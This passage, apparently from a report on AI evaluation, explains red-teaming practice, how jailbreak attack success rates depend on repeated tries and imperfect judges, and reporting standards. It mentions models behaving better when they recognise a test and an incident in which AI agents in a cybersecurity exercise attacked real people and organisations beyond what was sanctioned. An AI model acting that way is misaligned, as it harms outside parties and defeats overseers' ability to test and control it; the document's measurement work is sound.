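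STAR also matched raters to the group under attack. Raters from that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other raters, the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The same table gives 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, so the combined figure should be about 41%. The true gap is therefore probably nearer 4 points than 15. The combined difference was statistically significant, but when the two rules were analysed separately, only hate speech showed a significant difference, at 50% against 41%. Matching attackers to the group made no significant difference to their success, so the case for matching raters is stronger.

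Detailed instructions discourage people from looking for harms the instructions don't mention. One practitioner in the Data & Society study liked having a list of known harms but had noticed that people "lean back on that list" even when told to go beyond it. Assigning areas to some participants and letting others choose their own would cover the known harms and let people find unexpected ones. Ganguli and colleagues also thought that combining the two approaches might be worthwhile.

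### Experts, crowds, public events and competitions

Organisers can recruit red teamers in four main ways, and each suits a different kind of claim.

| Form | Typical time and reward | What it can show best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | Up to several months, for a fee | That a serious failure requiring specialist knowledge is possible | Failures outside the chosen specialities |
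| Crowd workers | 30 to 50 minutes per task, for pay | How several models compare under the same attack conditions | Failures that take skill or patience to find |
| Public events | Under an hour per session, often for points | What people with varied backgrounds can find without much preparation | Failures that need long investigation |
| Paid competitions | As long as entrants choose within the deadline, for prizes | That an unusual and well-documented flaw exists | How often people tried and failed |

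Experts are essential when only a specialist can recognise a failure. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether crowd workers who asked about making weapons knew enough to judge the answers. Experts also tend to get more time and better access. In two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, testing before release lasted six or seven months.

The company developing the AI system usually chooses the experts, and its choice determines which risks they examine. Experts who work for a developer also usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which can suppress findings. Some told Singh and colleagues that they had chosen not to raise a safety issue with the company because doing so might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later. One interviewee suggested that governments and charitable foundations should pay some red teamers instead, which would reduce the conflict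 of interest.

The best-known public red-team event took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in 2023. According to the organisers' report, quoted by OODA Loop, 2,244 participants tested eight models over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* gives a total of 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges, or about eight per participant. CyberScoop reported that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

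The participants included 220 community college students and others whom technology companies rarely consult. One student told Singh and colleagues that she had asked about her small home town in India and received only a vague answer. Few professional testers would have thought to ask this question or known enough to check the reply. The failure is mild, but a company that relied on its usual testers might not learn how its model handles places barely mentioned online.

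The rewards at such an event also affect what people try. KQED describes a game board that offered 20 points for making a model produce false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for making it show bias against a group. Despite the higher reward for bias, only 7% of the sampled conversations concerned sexism, racism or hatred of groups, perhaps because people found those challenges harder. Feffer and colleagues warn that when time is short, participants target whatever is easiest to break and may leave more complex risks untested.

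A later DEF CON contest offered prizes and asked for more than isolated failures. The winner of the prize for the best single submission explains in an account published by CSET that entrants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a document that states what a model is supposed to do. This format gives entrants a reason to investigate one problem thoroughly. But they have no reason to submit failed attempts, so a contest provides little evidence of how hard the system was to break.

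### Access, safeguards and timing

Most outside testers use a model through an API with its safeguards in place, though companies sometimes give experts a version without them. CSET suggests that any exercise meant to test safeguards should include both versions. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed against the unguarded model and 4 of the same 100 succeed against the guarded one. The safeguards stopped 36 of the 40, and the company also knows what an attacker could get by bypassing them. If testers had only the guarded version, the 4 successes could mean that the model is fairly safe or that a filter is blocking most attacks on a dangerous one.

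Most practitioners in the Data & Society study thought red teaming worked best shortly before release, after other tests. One said her team did it only for major releases, because doing it for every change would be too expensive and slow. Testing before release matters most if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody can take them back.

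Before a system is released, the red team has no ordinary users to learn from. CSET therefore recommends releasing the system to a small group first, so that the team can see how people use it. CSET also recommends repeating exercises regularly, because the model, its safeguards and the members of the team all change.

The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining red teaming with other tests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, one of them a meal planner. According to NIST's briefing for the red teamers, model testing checks whether an application has the required abilities and safeguards, red teaming tests whether people can induce it to break the rules, and field testing examines how regular use affects people.

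Red teaming and field testing together can separate what a system can do from what it usually does. If red teamers get a meal planner to ignore an allergy but no field tester encounters the problem, the fault is real but probably uncommon among people like the field testers. If field testers encounter the problem and the red team did not, the red team was imitating the wrong people.

NIST (2025) concludes that all three stages can produce both expert judgements of the conversations and the testers' own impressions. The pilot combined these into a structured set of scores. It covered only seven applications, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that the scores predict harm after release.

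### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. None of the six exercises they examined led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems remained. Internal teams have reasons not to recommend stopping a release, and outside teams lack the power to stop one. One security practitioner in the Data & Society study called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results.

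The release record is weaker evidence than it seems. Weidinger and colleagues note that companies often publish red-team results alongside new models, so an exercise that prevented a release might never become public. A company may also have fixed a problem well enough that it didn't need to hold the model back. The lack of detail about repairs is a better reason for suspicion, because a company that had fixed its model could usually provide some evidence of the fix without helping attackers.

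Defenders of red teaming argue that it finds failures nobody had listed beforehand. Feffer and colleagues agree, since all six exercises they examined uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But someone chose to publicise these exercises, and others that found nothing new may have attracted less attention.

Earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations made it much less toxic. But when people attacked that model in the Anthropic study, they found it no harder to break than one that hadn't been shown the examples. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the red team.

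Anthropic also used findings from the same study to change the assistant. It trained a second model to score harmfulness, using the participants' choices between replies. One version of the assistant then generated 16 replies and offered only the two that scored as least harmful. By the participants' ratings, this version was the hardest to attack, although it often stayed harmless by dodging the question.

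The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that in a more recent exercise, a two-day event linked to ARIA, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail. The results were never made public, so other developers could not check or use them.

Critics who call red teaming theatre are right when a company uses an exercise as proof of safety, but not when it uses one to discover problems. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe", said a practitioner in the Data & Society study, who described a separate stage in which people measure how widespread a newly found problem is. To tell whether an exercise is for show, one can ask what result would have changed the company's plans. If no finding would have delayed the release or changed the product, the exercise can do little except reassure people. Feffer and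 colleagues want organisers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, who must fix any problems and how to check that the fixes work.

### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose that 1,000 attacks all fail. If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1,000. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the team can be fairly confident that the true success rate is lower. (For n failed attacks, the limit is roughly 3/n.) But a rate of 0.3% would still produce about 3,000 successful attacks in a million similar attempts, and an attacker who finds one that works can repeat or share it.

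Even this modest reassurance holds only if the 1,000 attacks are a random sample of those the system will face, and a red team's attacks never are. Anthropic's data contain almost 39,000 attacks but no evidence about harmful code, because no red teamer asked for any. When one person makes 600 attacks from the same template, they count as closer to one independent attempt than to 600.

Deciding when to stop is also difficult. Most organisers fix the time or budget, but a team may still be finding new problems when it reaches its deadline. If a team stops finding problems earlier, it may have run out of ideas rather than found them all.

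Using two teams makes it possible to estimate roughly how many kinds of failure remain unfound, similar to how ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of failure and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 15 may be about half of all the kinds that exist, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. However, if both teams look for easy failures, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two teams with different backgrounds are therefore more informative than two similar ones.

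Finding no failures is even weaker evidence of safety if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves better during tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Developers train models on conversations from earlier red teams, as Anthropic did, and a model may become cautious mainly towards messages that resemble them. Red-team messages contain plenty of cues, since their subjects differ so much from those in real users' complaints.

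Suppose the model recognises 90% of the 1,000 attacks as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 attacks are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. In practice, the team doesn't know how many attacks the model recognised, so it can't calculate the limit. More attacks in the same style wouldn't help much.

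A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a positive finding less than a negative one, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever prompted the model to write them. The test can still exaggerate a risk if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and does something it would not do in real use.

If a model refuses a red team's request but grants the same request to an ordinary user, the red team's result does not apply to ordinary use. Red teams can make the model less likely to recognize a test by basing their messages on real conversations and using the finished product as ordinary users would. Field tests like NIST's provide a partial check on whether the model behaves differently during red teaming.

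## What an attack success rate measures

Red-team studies often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. A rate of 60% depends as much on how the researchers ran and scored the attacks as on the system under attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use rates that measure different things. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

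### The parts of a rate

Suppose a red team wants to know how easily people can get dangerous information about drugs from the medical-advice chatbot. Before it can report a rate, it has to settle five things:

- Goals: which requests to try, and which larger population of requests they represent.
- Conditions: what the attacker knows and can do, and how the chatbot is set up.
- Success criterion: what kind of answer would be harmful, such as one with a dose that someone could act on.
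- Judge: who or what applies the criterion to each answer.
- Counting rule: how the results of several tries become one result for each goal.

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once, and it is easy to overlook which one is reported. Suppose a team writes 50 requests, each with a different goal, and sends each one 20 times. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the success rate is 10% of attempts. If those 100 answers came from 40 different requests, it is also 80% of goals. Published rates are usually shares of goals, even though the name suggests a share of attacks.

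Chouldechova and colleagues treat the published figure as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand. This is the chance that a goal from the population succeeds, under the stated conditions and counting rule, if a perfect judge applied the criterion. Comparing two rates makes sense only if their estimands match and both estimates are accurate.

### How repeated tries raise the rate

If each try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

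P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better.

One published study compared two attacks on the same model and concluded that attack A, with a success rate of 0.89, was more effective than attack B, with 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the researchers collected 392 answers per request for A and picked the most promising one, but collected only one answer per request for B. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A may still be the better attack, but to find out, researchers would have to give B 392 tries per request as well.

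The same study had claimed that certain settings made the model more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 requests, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose under settings that made the model's answers more varied. These settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance on each try can add up to a large one over many tries. For example, if two requests have chances of 40% and 0%, the average is 20%, and 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on the first request and never on the second, for a rate of 50%. If the chances are 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but the rate after 49 tries is about 96%.

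Repeating an unaltered request can therefore succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 tries for each request, but they tried the unaltered requests only once. For one of the safest models they tested, that single try gave a success rate of 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each and got 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should also report one for plain repetition.

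Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on 50 requests. The first attack had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and the second had 32% with a single answer. When both could have at most five answers, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new limit also forced the first attack to search from one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

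The figure of 98% for 392 tries assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but the rate cannot exceed 10%, however often the attacker tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls as a power of the number of tries. If the power is one half, for example, halving that share takes four times as many tries. Researchers who want to predict the result of hundreds of tries therefore need to try each request several times, because an average from single tries doesn't show how much requests differ.

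Some researchers use a stricter rule, such as the one in *The Great Pretender* (2026), where an attack succeeds on a request only if all k tries work. An attack that works half the time would score 99.9% over ten tries under the at-least-once rule and 0.1% under the every-time rule. The at-least-once rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and recognise a useful answer, while the every-time rule is better for measuring how dependable an attack is.

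Many attacks also have adjustable parts, so researchers can report either the success rate of the best single version or the share of requests for which at least one tested version worked. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the second rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher across two families of attacks and three models.

### Requests that are not harmful

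A high attack success rate is alarming only if complying with the requests would be wrong. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests on the first try, without any jailbreak. This is probably because some of the requests were harmless, though the models may also have been very unsafe. For example, one request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

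Chu and colleagues singled out requests about political activities because attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven requests were borderline, and complying with the other two would not have broken it. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups, without giving details of a campaign. A model that replies "yes, tell me more" has not written anything the policy forbids.

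Differences between categories are hard to interpret even when all the requests are harmful. If a model complies with 70% of requests about crime and 40% of requests about hate speech, its safeguards may be weaker for crime, or the crime requests may have been milder. If the requests are sampled from what users actually send, the comparison shows which kind of harmful request the system grants more often in real use, but not which safeguard is stronger in absolute terms.

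### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let a be the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it miscounts. For single tries, the expected rate is

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. The following error rates would produce these scores.

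| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes caught (TPR) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Failures miscounted (FPR) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected rate | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Such a gap can arise even when the same judge scores both systems and is equally accurate on both, because accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake into one number.

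Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System 1, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for System 2, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5.

Judges' error rates do differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the attack success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

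Wrongly counting failed attacks as successes matters much more when each request is tried many times. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If those mistakes are independent, and a request counts as a success when any of 392 tries is flagged, the measured success rate will be 98%, the same as if 1% of the answers had been harmful and the judge had made no mistakes.

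### What automated judges count as success

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most large studies use automated ones. The crudest kind searches an answer for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and counts a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a language model that followed written criteria and with a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The table gives the share of requests that each judge counted as successes. The first two rows combine results from three small models, and the last two are for one of them, Llama 2 7B.

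| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Another attack | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unaltered requests, one answer each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered requests, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The attack family in the first row ranked first of eight when judged by refusal phrases and last when judged by written criteria. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 selected answers and found that 31 only restated the request. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. In the second row, the trained classifier counted no successes where the model with written criteria counted many, so the classifier is not simply more lenient.

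When the model answered each request 100 times, some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One researcher's informal reading put the true success rate at about 42%, close to the 50% from written criteria. If that estimate is roughly right, repeating the requests revealed a real weakness, since all of them had failed when the model answered only once, but counting every answer without a refusal as a success makes that weakness look more than twice as large as it is.

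*PandaGuard* (2025) likewise found that a crude judge of this kind gave far higher attack success rates than language-model judges did. Its agreement with them was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.071 to 0.126.

### Checks against human labels

Researchers check how often a judge is wrong by having people label a sample of the same answers. The error rates they find range from low to very high, largely because the samples differ.

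In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers drawn at random from over 32,000. They agreed on 93.4%, and three language models agreed with one or other of them on 88.5% to 97.1%. By this measure, the models were about as good as a second expert. However, simple agreement can be high just because most answers are easy to classify.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result for automated judges, using 6,642 human labels on answers by four models under five attacks. People found only 1,437 of the answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives this percentage as 78%, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the automated judges did little better than chance. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

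The sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right, so judges are probably more accurate across all answers than this study suggests. But the flagged answers determine a best-of-many rate, because one flagged answer is enough to count a request as a success. One attack, which tried each request up to 10,000 times, had the highest success rate in the researchers' main example before they accounted for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

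Other checks report enough to calculate both error rates. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards against requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Its judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers, counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless about the topic, such as advice on prevention.

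*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked 270 answers and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are shares of all 270 answers, so they can't be used in the formula. The paper's other figures imply that the judge counted about 13% of the failures as successes and missed about 13% of the real successes.

The table applies the formula to each judge for a weak attack, with a true rate of 10%, and a strong one, with a true rate of 80%.

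| Judge | Real successes caught | Failures miscounted | Expected rate if truth is 10% | Expected rate if truth is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 76% | 2% | 10% | 62% |
| *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 22% | 81% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 13% | 21% | 72% |

Two of these judges would more than double the measured success rate of the weak attack. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* describes its rates as conservative lower bounds because its judge missed more successes than it wrongly counted in a labelled sample. Most answers in that sample were unsafe. With the same error rates, the judge would overstate any true success rate below about 50%.

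When a judge misses many successes, an attack whose true success rate is above a study's cut-off can score below it. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Given their judge's overall error rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology the judge missed 33% of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. Some attacks still reached the cut-off in biology against an older model, which suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes on some attacks than on others. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some universal attacks but don't expect this to change how the models compare.

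Judge error can also create an apparent difference between models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 313 requests. o1 was significantly safer when scored by an automated judge (p of about 0.004), but with human labels the scores were 92% and 90%, a gap that would often arise by chance (p of about 0.38).

Human labels are a better standard, but they also contain errors and disagreements. Two annotators in the FAR.AI study agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed with a kappa of 0.69.

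### Correcting for the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating a judge's error rates from human labels and then inverting the formula, as epidemiologists have done since the 1970s with imperfect screening tests. If the judge in *SARSteer* gave a new attack a success rate of 20%, the corrected rate would be (0.20 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 7%.

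The correction is itself uncertain, because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this. With the 500 labels from *SARSteer*, the interval around the 7% runs from about 3% to 12%, even if the 20% has almost no sampling error. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a few successes and a few failures, then labelling more of whichever contributes more to the uncertainty. When attacks rarely succeed, that usually means labelling more failures.

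*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting a success rate for the judge's errors becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that its true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) is small. A judge that is right 54% of the time on equal numbers of successes and failures has a TPR − FPR of 0.08. The correction divides by this number, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate. With a judge this weak, it is better to use a different judge or have people label the answers.

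Researchers can save money by estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every model, but this assumes that the rates are the same for all models. The case of Claude 2.1 shows that they may differ.

The choice of answers to label also affects estimates of how many successes a judge misses. For two of its models, FAR.AI sampled about equal numbers of answers that the judge had called successes and failures. If most attacks fail, such a sample contains too few of the judge's "failures", which include the successes it missed. The sample would then understate the share of missed successes, unless the researchers weight the answers to restore their original proportions. Researchers can't use a sample made up only of flagged answers, like the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, to estimate how many successes the first judge missed.

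### When every attack fails

A rate of zero also needs an error margin. After n failed tries, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so 1,000 failures are still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%. This bound assumes that the tries are independent, that the attacks are a fair sample, and that the judge would detect any success. If the judge catches 76% of successes, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n.

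The bound also depends on what n counts. Suppose the 1,000 tries are 20 requests sent 50 times each. If requests differ in difficulty, the tries provide strong evidence about those 20 requests and much weaker evidence about others. For the share of all such requests that would succeed within 50 tries, n is 20, and the bound is about 14%.

Finally, an attacker who keeps trying can have a much higher chance of success than the bound for a single try. For example, 1,000 failures can't rule out a 0.3% chance of success per try, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 69%.

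*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest estimates to forecast how the risk grows as a system handles more queries. This method uses more information than a count of zero failures, but its accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match those that users will send.

### When a rate is the wrong result

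Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that produces no rate. If a tester gets the medical chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, the company needs the conversation, the conditions under which it happened, and a fix. Knowing that this happened in 3 of 40 tries adds little, unless the company runs the same tries again after the fix. Asking for a rate may make the exercise worse, because testers can raise the rate by repeating attacks that already work instead of looking for new ones.

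A rate is also premature if people have not agreed on what counts as a successful attack. For a contested harm such as stereotyping, a 30% rate may reflect the judge's view of stereotypes as much as the model's behaviour. In such cases, the individual ratings and the reasons for them are more useful than the rate.

A success rate calculated over attacks, rather than over goals, depends mostly on which attacks were tried. FAR.AI built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and 6.3% of them were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. An experienced red teamer put together another 500, and 77% of those met the same standard. Neither figure measures the model's general vulnerability, and a defender would learn more from how much effort a working attack takes.

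To account for effort, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives full credit for a success at the first step and less the longer a success takes. This produces a single score, but the size of the discount is a choice, and a low score could mean either few successes or slow ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of tries, which shows success and effort separately and lets readers choose the number of tries that fits their attacker.

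Timm and colleagues estimate effort in dollars. Finding one universal attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give only a minimum cost for those models. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

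## What reports disclose

A reader can adjust an attack success rate for a lenient judge or repeated tries only if the report gives the judge's error rates and the number of tries. Readers of studies with people also depend on what the report includes. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers often leave out the model version, the prompts and settings, the interface, how they checked that participants followed the rules, and how the study departed from its plan.

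### The minimum record

For a user study, an outsider needs at least the following.

| Item | What to report | What readers may get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Who could take part, where the researchers found them, what they paid | They may apply the result to people quite unlike the participants |
| Arms | How the researchers assigned people, and what each group could use | They may take a gain over a search engine for a gain over nothing |
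| Model version | Exact version, dates, access route, settings and safeguards | They may apply the result to a system that has since changed |
| Deviations | The planned primary outcome and every departure from the plan | They may take an outcome chosen afterwards for the planned one |
| Dropout | How many people each arm had at the start, at the end and in the analysis | They may compare groups that no longer match |

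Reporting how many people started and finished in each arm lets readers work out how much dropout could have changed the result. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to use the medical chatbot and 100 to go without it, and 50 in each arm would choose the right kind of care. If 20 people in the second arm who would have chosen wrongly drop out, that arm scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, against 50% in the chatbot arm, and the chatbot appears to do harm. Readers can't detect this from the two percentages alone, but with the counts they can work out that the second arm's full result lies between 50%, if all 20 would have been wrong, and 70%, if all would have been right.

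Red teaming needs a longer record because so much depends on what the testers tried.

| Item | What to report | What readers may get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whom the testers imitated and what harm they sought | They may take resistance to amateurs for resistance to experts |
| Access | What the testers could see and change | They may underestimate an attacker who has more access |
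| Effort | Testers' skills and hours, and the tries per goal | They may take a weak search for a strong system |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on | They may take the bare model's behaviour for the product's |
| Counting rule | What counts as one success, and out of what total | They may compare a share of attempts with a share of goals |
| Judge | Who or what decided, with error rates | They may take the judge's mistakes for successes |
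| Failed attempts | How many there were and of what kinds | They can't calculate a rate or see what nobody tried |

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows why a report needs to state its counting rule. In July 2026, AI agents given a cybersecurity exercise attacked real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. A report could give this result as 8% of runs or as 19 actions. To calculate the rate for Mythos 5, readers would also need to know how many of the 122 runs used that model.

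Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) notes that in a harder version of the exercise, the agents sometimes received the wrong instructions, written for a different version, which made the task seem impossible. An agent whose task seems impossible may be more likely to look for a way around the rules, so it matters how many of the 10 runs had the wrong instructions.

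AISI made another setup error in a later test, which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. But a misconfiguration had started both models further inside the network than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models' safeguards were off and that no human defenders were watching. Because AISI disclosed these conditions, readers can see that the test showed the models could take over a small, unwatched network from a starting point inside it, but did not show that they could break in.

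### Standards for reporting

Medicine has the longest experience with such checklists. Medical researchers use one called CONSORT to report randomised trials, and in 2020 its extension CONSORT-AI added 14 items for trials of AI. These include the version of the algorithm, the policy on updates, and how people worked with the system. A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers what researchers should write down before a trial begins. *Principles and Guidelines* objects that both checklists assume a medical setting and a system that stays the same, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot halfway through a study.

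Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz proposed the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for documenting rating studies in language research. The form has questions about the system, the sample of outputs, the raters, the experimental design, ethics, and each quality that the raters scored. The details about each quality are especially useful because two studies can both report "helpfulness" after asking raters quite different questions.

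*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

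The criteria on interpretation go furthest beyond current practice. Under them, a report should state what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, whether anyone registered this in advance, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. In one example of a good answer, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and that a higher score will count only as a reason for more testing.

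All the information has to be in one document. A developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for the human scores in the original paper unless its own report includes them. This strict rule prevents a common confusion. McCaslin and colleagues point out that, for its report on the model o3, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who compared o3's score with human scores on the original test would be comparing answers to different kinds of question.

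McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring system on several published model reports to check the wording of the criteria, and had five people score two recent reports to see whether the scorers agreed. They then clarified the criteria. These tests assessed the standard more than they surveyed the industry, but McCaslin and colleagues also argue, citing earlier reviews, that model reports often omit basic details of method.

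STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by clearly describing a bad test. It is also meant mainly for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues include some advice on uplift studies but call it preliminary, and they warn that meeting the standard is not enough for uplift studies or red teaming. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers random assignment, dropout or the number of failed attacks. The 33 guidelines for AI trials address some of these omissions, but only for trials.

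### Reading AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra

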